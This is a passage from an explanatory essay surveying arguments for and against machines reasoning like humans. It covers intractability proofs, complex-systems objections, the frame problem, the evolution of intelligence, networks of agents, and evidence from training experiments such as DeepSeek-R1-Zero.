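According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it significant that the samples in the proof aren't completely arbitrary, because some program must be able to generate them quickly. Human behaviour meets this condition if human thinking is a tractable computation. But the output of a cryptographic function also meets it, because a computer can calculate the output quickly, even though cryptographers designed the function to be nearly impossible to work backwards from. Since many unlearnable patterns meet the condition, meeting it doesn't show that human behaviour is unlearnable.

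Someone might try to repair the proof by finding such patterns in human behaviour. For instance, people can encrypt a message by hand, and no learner could predict the result without the secret key. But another person couldn't either, so this wouldn't reveal a human ability that the machine lacks. People also need pen and paper for long procedures, and a learner that sees the written steps has an easier task than one that sees only the result. Guerzhoy thinks a successful repair would have to identify a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and interesting in its own right.

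An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, suggests a better reply. If famous competitors usually win, betting on the more famous one is a good rule. The correlation explains why the rule works, but not how anyone would discover it. Similarly, although the structure in human behaviour guarantees that good shortcuts exist, a learning method may not be able to find them in a reasonable time. This is a fair reason to doubt that learning will succeed, but it doesn't prove that learning will fail.

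Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or the supposedly hard problems have quick solutions. The argument counts against the claim that no physical process could produce such creatures in a feasible time. It is weaker against the claim that engineers can't build a system with human-level language in the next few decades, because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and it didn't work by copying samples of human behaviour.

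Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. That year, van Rooij restated the argument in an article for psychologists. The article presents the theorem as established, doesn't discuss the critique, and says the sun will die before machine learning produces artificial general intelligence. The preprint said that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition. The published version changed "possibly" to "realistically", which doesn't address the gap in the proof.

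Some of the article's advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Like Centaur's critics, the article warns psychologists not to assume that a model that predicts behaviour also explains it, since people could predict the tides long before they could explain them.

The theorem fails as a proof about human reasoning unless someone can show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. Its conclusion could still be true, and observations can provide evidence for or against it. Van Rooij and colleagues say existing systems don't meet even their very low standard. But a chatbot that answers typed questions in sensible sentences beats chance by an enormous margin, because almost no random string of characters is something a person would write. They also say AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. That may be true, but a system can still meet their standard if those situations are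 rare, because the formula gives common situations more weight.

A defender of the intractability claim could reply that the situations in which chatbots succeed are too simple. Researchers could test this by measuring how much data and computing a system needs to reach a fixed level of accuracy as situations become longer and more varied. Exponential growth in these requirements would support the claim. Slow growth over a wide range would count against the practical conclusion, although no finite set of measurements could establish what happens for situations of unlimited size.

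### Whether mathematics can describe a mind

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a broader claim from their earlier book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They hold that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems, whose behaviour no model that we can create will capture. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the book's argument roughly as follows:

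1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in a way that predicts their behaviour.
5. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

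The fourth premise relies on complex systems being non-Markovian and non-ergodic. In a non-Markovian system, what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. In a non-ergodic system, averages over time or over many cases lose important information.

A simple gamble illustrates the second property. In each round, a player tosses a coin, and their wealth grows by 50% for heads or shrinks by 40% for tails. The average wealth of a large group of players is expected to grow by 5% a round. But a player who starts with £100 and gets one head and one tail ends up with £90, and almost everyone who keeps playing eventually loses nearly everything. So the group average is a bad guide to what happens to one player over time.

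Yet a few lines of arithmetic describe this game completely, so being non-ergodic doesn't by itself make a system impossible to model. Being non-Markovian doesn't either, since a model can take a long history into account, as language models do when they process thousands of earlier words. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that the rules of the gamble stay fixed, while people keep changing the topics and purposes of their conversations. According to their book, there is no distribution from which to sample adequate training material for language. Rapaport points out that this objection applies only to statistical learning from samples, not to every way of building a model.

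He finds a similar gap in the argument as a whole. The book says that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", so its conclusion needs the extra premise that no other type is possible. Without a proof of that premise, the argument shows at most that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics. He adds that Stefan Thurner and colleagues, specialists whom the book cites on complex systems, reject the view that such systems are incomprehensible and describe them as algorithmic.

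Rapaport also questions whether a perfect model is necessary. The book's standard for self-driving cars is the kind of reliability that mathematical proof can provide, which human drivers don't have. A car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be an improvement, even if it sometimes made mistakes that no person would make. People also hold conversations without being able to predict exactly what the other person will say.

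The third premise has a related weakness, because it assumes that reproducing an ability requires copying the system that has it. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies the internal process in detail, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. He thinks most AI researchers want simulation. Human abilities also vary, so there is no standard brain to copy, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range. Reasoning by a human-like procedure could require something closer to emulation, so Landgrebe and Smith's argument has more force against the claim that a machine reasons this way than against the claim that it gives correct answers.

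Even the simulation argument requires only that a program respond as the person might, not that it predict what the person will actually say. Similarly, a weather model can generate a realistic day of weather even though it can't forecast the weather on a particular day next year.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith respond to two common arguments for artificial general intelligence. They find serious problems with the argument from Deutsch's principle about simulating physical systems. They also argue that prominent benchmarks have become unreliable because of leaked test questions, badly designed tests and deliberate optimisation for high scores. If correct, these responses remove reasons for thinking that artificial general intelligence is possible, but they don't show that it is impossible.

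Landgrebe and Smith's central claim is that nobody will ever build the models needed for cognitive behaviour in open-ended, changing environments. The best evidence against it would be a system that coped with such an environment for a long time at least as well as people do. For example, a fleet of cars could drive for years on ordinary roads, including unfamiliar ones, with fewer serious accidents than human drivers in the same conditions. The book also calls mastery of language necessary and sufficient for artificial general intelligence, so a machine that could converse about as well as people do, over months and on varied topics, would count heavily against their claim. They would need to say in advance what counts as mastery, and the standard could not be perfection, since people would fail that too.

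### Knowing what to ignore

Open-ended situations are difficult partly because almost anything could matter. Van Rooij and colleagues give the example of a chess player whose opponent angrily leaves the room. The player can wonder why, and may later use the incident in a novel. A chess program needs to consider only the board, but a person has to judge which of the facts they have learned over a lifetime are relevant.

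The difficulty first appeared as a technical problem in logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes pointed out that a program reasoning about actions needs information about what each action leaves unchanged. Painting a chair changes its colour but not its location, and a purely logical program can't conclude that the chair is still in the kitchen unless its premises include a statement that painting doesn't move it. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need nearly 100,000 such statements. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. Logicians later found good solutions to this version, such as general rules that let a program infer that a fact stays the same unless an action is known to change it.

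Philosophers also use the name "frame problem" for the wider problem of relevance. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a bomb. It pulls out the wagon with the battery on it, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes as it starts a proof about how the wagon's wheels will turn. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while it is listing the thousands it has decided to ignore.

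The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the frame problem is serious for computational theories of mind, because any belief might be relevant to any other. Someone with just 50 beliefs could combine them in about 10¹⁵ ways, which is too many to check. In Guerzhoy's classification, the frame problem is intractable in general, but Fodor's argument shows only that human-level language *may* be intractable. People often realise too late that something they knew was important, and Fodor doesn't claim that they always solve the problem exactly, so a machine could match them with methods that usually find the relevant beliefs.

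In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that no set of rules could capture human judgements of relevance. Someone betting on a horse race normally considers the horse's past results and its jockey. But it could matter that the horse is allergic to a plant growing near the track, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A programmer could add rules for such cases, but the program would need further rules to decide when those rules apply, and so on without end. Dreyfus concluded that people rely on know-how, which they gain by having bodies, needs and a shared way of life.

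This was a powerful objection to the AI of the time, which mostly depended on rules that programmers wrote. It is much weaker against a trained network, which doesn't have to look up a rule about which rule to use, because training has adjusted its numbers so that some parts of the input affect the output more than others. Dreyfus recognised in the 1992 edition of his book that neural networks avoid the need for explicit rules, but he argued that a network would generalise from examples as people do only if it shared human needs and had a human-like body.

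Researchers could test that version of his argument by giving a system with no body everyday problems that are new to it, each with one important fact hidden among many irrelevant ones, and comparing its choices with people's. If it found the important facts as reliably as people did, a human body wouldn't be necessary for that ability. The researchers could also keep adding irrelevant facts. If the system needed vastly more computing with each addition, or its accuracy collapsed while people's did not, that would support Fodor's worry.

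In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), Johannes Jaeger and colleagues make the more radical claim that thinking is not computation at heart, because algorithms can't completely capture how living things work out what matters. They argue that an algorithm can only solve a problem that someone has already defined for it, whereas a living thing faces undefined problems and must work out what matters before it can apply any rules. In their view, even a bacterium does this when it swims towards food. Food matters to the bacterium because it must constantly maintain and rebuild its body to survive, while a chess program aims to win only because its designers chose that goal.

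Even if only living things have goals of their own, it doesn't follow that a program can't work out for itself what problem it faces. A computer needs its input in an exact form, such as the numbers from a camera, but those numbers don't define a problem any more than the signals from a person's eyes do. A designer can also give a program a very general goal and leave it to discover what that involves. Similarly, natural selection favoured organisms that survived and reproduced, without specifying how they should do so.

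The claim also conflicts with the simulation argument, unless Jaeger and colleagues deny that a computer could simulate a living thing closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. If they deny this, a machine's success on a problem nobody had defined for it would be evidence against them. If they accept it, their argument is about what thinking is, and no test of a machine's behaviour could count against it.

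ARC-AGI-3 provides a little of this evidence, because players have to discover the goal of each game. But its designers decided in advance that there was a goal, that everything relevant was on a small grid and that only a few actions were possible. A better test would put a system in charge of a small museum for a year and ask it only to look after the place. The system would have to notice that a leaking gutter threatens the paintings, or that visitors have stopped coming because the bus route has changed. If it noticed and dealt with such problems as well as experienced human managers given the same instruction, it would be hard to argue that an algorithm can't work out what matters.

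## Whether full reasoning could arise without being designed

Human reasoning evolved without anyone understanding or planning it, so people might be able to build a machine that reasons before they can say exactly what reasoning is. This possibility weakens several arguments that machines can't reason like people, because those arguments depend on the premise that somebody would first have to understand the human mind well enough to model it.

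### Four meanings of "incidentally"

People who say that reasoning could arise without being designed may mean that nobody wrote the mechanism, nobody aimed for the ability, nobody intended it to be general, or nobody noticed when it appeared. Developers can aim for general reasoning and watch for it without writing the mechanism that produces it.

Researchers had long treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, learned instead from a single signal of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ended. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, although nobody had programmed either skill. But its developers wanted it to win, and they deliberately applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

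| Meaning | AlphaZero | Human reasoning | A possible network of specialised AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote the mechanism | True | True | Partly true: people built each agent, but perhaps not the way they combine |
| Nobody aimed at the ability | False for winning, true for particular skills | True | True of abilities that no single agent has |
| Nobody intended the generality | False | True | True |
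| Nobody noticed the result | False | True for most of prehistory | Possibly true |

Like AlphaZero, today's reasoning models are trained toward a chosen goal without being given the steps. Their developers deliberately reward correct answers to problems that take reasoning, so a model's ability to reason may surprise no one even though nobody programmed it to reason.

### The argument in premises

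The case for reasoning without a specification goes like this:

1. Some process selects systems for success at a range of tasks.
2. General reasoning improves success at those tasks by more than it costs.
3. The process can find systems that reason in this way.
4. So general reasoning may appear even if nobody specifies it.

Full reasoning may arise without being designed, but this is not certain, because the process could instead produce something that works nearly as well, such as a large collection of separate tricks.

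Silver and colleagues defend the stronger claim that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. To avoid hunger, a squirrel must recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the hiding place. Selecting for avoiding hunger therefore indirectly selects for perception, memory and some social intelligence. They expect many different rewards to have similar effects if the environment is rich enough.

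*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects that intelligence includes weighing conflicting aims, and that maximising a single number won't necessarily produce this ability. Silver and colleagues had pointed out that one number can combine several weighted aims, though somebody has to choose the weights. Evolution also suggests that the objection isn't decisive, since reproductive success works as a single measure and animals still came to weigh hunger against danger.

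*Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that reward maximisation doesn't explain the intelligence we observe. This objection has some merit, because Silver and colleagues accept that someone could design a reward to produce any behaviour. Saying that a behaviour "can be understood" as maximising some reward therefore rules out very little. The argument above assumes less than their hypothesis, since it requires only that some process favours success. The choice of tasks still matters a great deal. Selecting for success at Go produced a system that played Go extremely well but couldn't do unrelated tasks such as planning a holiday.

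### Whether success at tasks requires reasoning

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) partly supports the second premise. It proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide variety of multi-stage goals must have learned a model of its environment, which gives the probability that each action in each situation leads to each outcome.

The proof works by recovering the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. A researcher asks a robot to commit to one of two goals: the lever works at most 30 times in 100 tries, or it works more than 30 times. A robot good at achieving goals will choose the likelier one. The researcher then repeats the question with other numbers in place of 30. The number at which the robot switches goals reveals roughly how often the lever works.

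The error in a recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P is the true probability, n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible agent's. For an outcome with a probability of 50% and an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one, the error is at most about 10.5 percentage points if the agent can handle 51 sub-goals, and about 3.3 points if it can handle 501. But nobody could recover a useful model from an agent that is good only at goals it can reach with its next action.

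The proof assumes a finite world whose rules never change and an agent that can see all of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world and to agents that choose partly at random, although the randomness makes the recovered model less accurate.

Knowing what each action will do is only part of reasoning. An agent could know this and still be unable to write a mathematical proof or explain an odd result. The theorem also establishes only what a successful agent must contain, not whether any process will find one. It does suggest selecting for success at long and varied goals, because these require knowledge of how the world works, while immediate goals may not.

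Natural selection also favors reasoning only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and most species have survived without anything like human reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) note in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that greater intelligence can use more energy and delay maturity, and that an animal in a deadly environment may not live long enough to benefit from learning.

### What evolution's success tells us

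The best-known evidence that general reasoning can arise without being designed is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that people, who have foresight, should therefore be able to produce it too, probably within centuries. He acknowledges the possible objection that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for us to repeat.

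Repeating that history on a computer would certainly take a huge amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ nerve cells exist in animals at any one time, roughly a tenth of them in insects. They calculate that simulating a billion years of their evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, although the figures they list for each cell imply a lower limit nearer 10³⁴. The fastest computer at the time managed 10¹⁶. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting directly for intelligence, since much of natural selection acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say that the reduction could be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, and that they have no good way of telling.

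Human-level intelligence may have evolved by luck, and our own existence may be no evidence of how hard it is to evolve. Whether it evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved. This is called an observation selection effect.

Philosophers disagree about whether it does, and Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to show why. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

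According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails, so if you learn you are in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence that many observers exist. This makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before you learn your room number. The two effects cancel, leaving a probability of one half.

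The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. But it also makes us certain that infinitely many such observers exist, provided we already thought this even slightly possible. Many people find that too strong a conclusion to draw from so little. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that we evolved isn't evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, so we have to look for other evidence.

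### Evidence that survives the selection effect

Abilities that evolved more than once are one source of evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Any observers will find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestors, however unlikely that was, so the more useful evidence comes from other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. This kind of intelligence is therefore probably not extremely hard to evolve from simple nervous systems.

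This evidence has gaps. The common ancestor already had nerve cells, which might have taken extraordinary luck to evolve. The methods that work in a crow's brain might not scale up to human reasoning, just as a chess program's methods don't. And no other living species reasons as well as people do, though this may be partly because people drove their nearest rivals to extinction.

Timing provides further evidence. The economist Robin Hanson compared evolution to someone who has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and whose attempt we hear about only if it succeeds. In successful attempts, a lock that would normally take ten hours and one that would normally take a million years take about equally long to pick, so the times don't reveal how hard each lock was. But the time left at the end is typically about as long as the time between one hard lock and the next, so having plenty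 of time left suggests that there were few hard locks.

Intelligence took about four-fifths of Earth's habitable period to evolve. If evolution had to get through seven hard steps, only about 21% of the planets where intelligence evolved would have produced it this early (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). With twenty hard steps, the figure would be about 1%. The model therefore counts strongly against hundreds of hard steps, but it allows a few of almost any difficulty. It also implies that at most one occurred in the six million years since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees. But the physicist Brandon Carter concluded from the same dates that if intelligence were very easy to evolve, it would probably have appeared much sooner. In 2025, Daniel Mills and colleagues questioned whether there were any hard steps, and suggested that environmental changes, such as rising oxygen, determined the timing.

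Computer science offers an objection to the idea that full reasoning could arise without being designed. Psychologists often explain how people can think fast enough by saying that evolution equipped them with good shortcuts. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examine three such theories and prove that, in each, finding the right design is itself intractable for evolution, so the appeal to evolution only moves the difficulty from thinking to evolving. They add that classical rationality, in which the mind always works out the best action, would be tractable to evolve but intractable to carry out.

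Like the theorem about learning from people, this one shows that a general problem is hard, but the case evolution faced may have been easier. Still, Rich and colleagues are right that the fact that evolution produced human reasoning doesn't explain how it did so, and therefore doesn't show that a different search would succeed. Unlike evolution, current language model training can draw on text by people who could already reason, so it may not have to repeat the hardest parts of the search.

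### Whether human reasoning was a by-product

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, doubted that it could explain the human mind. He argued in 1870 that natural selection gives a species only what it needs, and that prehistoric people, who had no need for philosophy, law or chess, could have managed with a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human development.

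Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, answers that prehistoric life needed more reasoning than Wallace thought. Plants and animals defend themselves with poison, speed or armour, and people overcome these defences by cooperating and working out causes and effects. Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon, for example, smoke armadillos out of their burrows and block the other exits. When one group couldn't find its armadillo, they pushed a knotted vine down the hole and twirled it while some of them listened at the surface to find where to dig.

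Pinker suggests that people think abstractly by reusing these abilities for new subjects. We say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, and also that an inheritance went to Fred or that a light went from green to red. In each case, we can infer that whatever went from X to Y is now at Y and no longer at X. A mind that can reason about objects in space can therefore begin to reason about ownership, and eventually about variables in an equation.

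On this account, natural selection favoured causal and social reasoning directly, while higher mathematics was a by-product. Pinker himself gives only a minor role to exaptation, the use of an old trait for a new purpose. He predicts that genes affecting language and intelligence will show signs of selection, and cites FOXP2, a gene involved in speech. That example is weaker now because in 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues found no evidence of recent selection on FOXP2 in a larger and more varied sample of people.

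If Mercier and Sperber are right that reasoning evolved for argument, then the ability to solve a puzzle alone is a by-product. If so, training machines to convince people may produce good reasoning, but it may also make them skilled at defending bad conclusions.

Wallace's puzzle supports the idea that selection for one set of tasks can produce abilities that go well beyond them. But Pinker stresses that abstract reasoning doesn't come easily. In most times and places, people have counted "one, two, many", and their natural ideas about motion resemble medieval physics more than Newton's. Evolution produced minds that could learn and invent mathematics, but people needed thousands of years of shared work to develop it. A machine might similarly acquire the capacity for some kind of reasoning by accident and not show it until somebody taught it the method.

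### Generality from many specialised agents

General reasoning might also arise from a network of AI systems, even if no single system is general. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis in *Distributional AGI Safety*. An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code. In their example, an agent that can't write a financial report alone asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combines the results. If millions of agents could find and hire each other, the network might be able to do nearly anything a person can, even though each developer had built only a narrow tool.

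Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) use a simple model in *Organizing Intelligence* to show how much specialists can gain by combining. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which penalises weaknesses, so each specialist alone gets 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill, so its competence is 5. The gain depends on the members having different weaknesses, so combining a hundred copies of an AI model that can't read a clock doesn't remove that weakness.

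In practice, AI agents have been poor at working together. Imas and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues in which adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September 2026 that less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier came from coordination between agents, and that the rest came from single agents working for a long time. He added that agents trained together easily end up working separately. These problems with current systems don't show that a network could never be general. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to have some advantages over human organisations, since agents can exchange information very quickly and may be copies of one model with the same aims.

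*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) argues that researchers should build the missing part, a layer that checks results, tracks progress and decides when to stop. If so, generality would come from deliberate design. Tomašev and colleagues think that a better coordinating program could make a network of agents general quite suddenly, but that the agents might not need one if they trade skills directly. Gharbawi, in *The gathering swarm*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog, compares this kind of network to an ant colony, which solves problems without a leader. He accepts that the agents might develop conflicting goals, but notes that human societies cope with the same problem through shared norms and institutions.

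A network of specialists may also not count as general. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that it should, because human intelligence consists mostly of brittle expertise in particular fields. This fairly describes much professional work, but people also invent new fields and learn unfamiliar methods. A network that could only pass each problem to an existing expert would fail on problems that had no expert.

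### What a judge still has to specify

A builder may not need to define reasoning if the training tasks reward it, just as AlphaZero's developers didn't have to define a good opening. But anyone checking whether a system has matched human reasoning still has to fill in all five blanks of the claim. They can't simply reuse the builder's score, because the system may have raised it by some means other than reasoning.

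The tests also have to cover abilities that nobody planned, because a tester who checks only what the developers were trying to achieve will miss them. It is better to start from a broad list of human abilities, add unfamiliar tasks not used in training, and repeat the tests when the system gains new tools or a new way of coordinating its parts.

Networks need their own tests because, as Gharbawi warns, benchmarks for single agents would miss an ability that exists only in the group. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of abilities. For a fair comparison, each member should get as much time and computing power as the whole network, since one agent might succeed if it could work for longer.

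The tester should also record what any people in the network contribute. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own goals and hired people only for narrow jobs. But if those people supply the difficult inferences, the result doesn't show that an artificial system can make them. The tester must also specify whether the human standard is one person or a team, because a network of a thousand agents that outperforms an individual may still reason worse than a company with a thousand employees.

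## What training experiments show about unprogrammed reasoning

Language models are a good place to look for a process that could produce reasoning without a specification, because researchers can repeat part of the training, change one thing and see what happens.

### Why predicting text could reward reasoning

Suppose a story in the training data reads: "Tom left his keys in his blue coat, took the coat to the cleaner's and drove to the office. That evening he realised that his keys were at the". The next word is "cleaner's". A model that favours the last place mentioned will predict "office". To predict "cleaner's", it has to work out that the keys went with the coat, which the story never states.

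Pretraining rewards this through the score that Binz and colleagues used for Centaur, −ln *p* (lower is better), where *p* is now the probability the model gives to the actual next word. A model that gives "office" and "cleaner's" 50% each scores 0.69, while one that works out the answer and gives it 99% scores 0.01.

A model could also memorise the sentence, but this takes a lot of capacity when a problem has many versions. There are about 970,000 problems of the form (*a* − *b*) × *c* with whole numbers from 1 to 99. A model that has learned to subtract and multiply can answer all of them, including those it has never seen.

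However, pretraining also rewards copying common human mistakes, and few words in ordinary text require inference to predict, so it may only weakly encourage reasoning. Experiments can test whether models mostly learn methods or mostly memorize answers during pretraining.

### Tracing answers back to the training data

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied which pretraining documents influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million documents from the models' shared pretraining data and gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations. For every question, they estimated how much each sampled document had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. Measuring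 this directly would require retraining the model without each document in turn, which is impractical for millions of documents, so they used a mathematical approximation called an influence function.

The answer to a factual question, such as the height of the tallest mountain, appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Answers to reasoning questions almost never appeared in those documents, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with other slope questions that used different numbers. Many of the most influential documents for these questions contained a formula or code for calculating a slope.

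This is good evidence that the models weren't looking up their answers. But the models were applying procedures that people had written down to easy types of problem that they could already solve at least 80% of the time. If a model runs through the same steps for every slope, it isn't searching for anything, so Nwadike and colleagues wouldn't call that reasoning. Ruis and colleagues also compared questions only within each type, so their results don't show whether learning about slopes helps with anything else.

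*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers changed the training itself. They trained models on abstract data generated by simple procedures before training them on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The first stage improved the later training, so some of what a model learns about following procedures is useful even when the subject changes completely.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

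In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Emergence* (2025) notes that they took the idea from a physics essay, "More Is Different". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning among the group's examples. On such tasks, models did no better than guessing up to a certain size, and then did much better. If this was right, nobody could predict from small models what larger ones could do.

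In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a problem has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The model then solves the whole problem with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
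| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If larger models improve steadily from the top row to the bottom one, scores on a test that counts only complete solutions will barely change for a long time and then jump, while scores on a test that gives credit for each step will rise gradually.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports how nineteen models scored on a set of multi-step questions. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations scored close to zero, while those trained with more scored much higher. The researchers fitted a trend to the weaker models' accuracy on each separate step, and it correctly predicted the stronger models' accuracy on every step except the last. The last step was a simple division, so the failed prediction was most likely due to errors that had built up over the earlier steps.

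According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues later tried to avoid this problem by defining emergence by how well models predict text instead of by their size. Under their definition, an ability is emergent if models with a higher (worse) pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This doesn't always work either. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a case in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do.

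The dispute is mainly about whether abilities appear suddenly and whether anyone could have predicted them. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every jump, multi-step reasoning is still something that small models couldn't do and that nobody programmed. The jump is also real for anyone who needs the complete answer, since a model that gets 70% of steps right is nearly useless for ten-step problems.

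The table assumes the model never recovers from a mistake. Suppose it gets 5% of its steps wrong but notices and corrects half of those errors. Its chance of solving the problem then rises from 60% to about 78%. Training that rewards only correct final answers should therefore encourage checking, even if nobody asks for it.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model in roughly this way. The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, which had only been pretrained, and gave it problems with checkable answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a set format, with the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. They supplied no worked examples and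 didn't score the reasoning itself. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training procedure compared each attempt with the others:

A = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Here *r* is the attempt's reward. Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and four reach the right answer. Each correct attempt then gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the words of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve that problem.

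During training, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average human competitor scored 37.8%. The model also wrote much longer answers and checked them more. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. In one answer, about an equation with nested square roots, the model stopped partway through the algebra, wrote that it had an "aha moment" and went back to the original equation.

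The checking may have been less spontaneous than this sounds. The word "wait" was rare until late in training and became much more common after step 8,000. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, and they attribute a jump in both length and accuracy to this change. The change may also explain some of the late increase in "wait", since a model with more room can recheck more of its work.

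The model had also seen a lot of reasoning before this training began. According to the paper's supplement, the pretraining data included a substantial amount of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether those answers explained the result, the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released the month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After the training, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on the same exam, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally tuned version. Copying from reasoning models can't explain this, but learning from people still could, because people also reconsider their reasoning in writing.

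The same training failed on two base models that DeepSeek tried early on, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. As their answers grew longer, these models tended to repeat themselves, and their AIME scores hardly improved. Rewarding correct answers was therefore not enough by itself, and the result depended heavily on what the base model could already do.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws it out

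Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested how much the base models could already do by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved a share about nine percentage points higher than its trained version did when each had 128 attempts.

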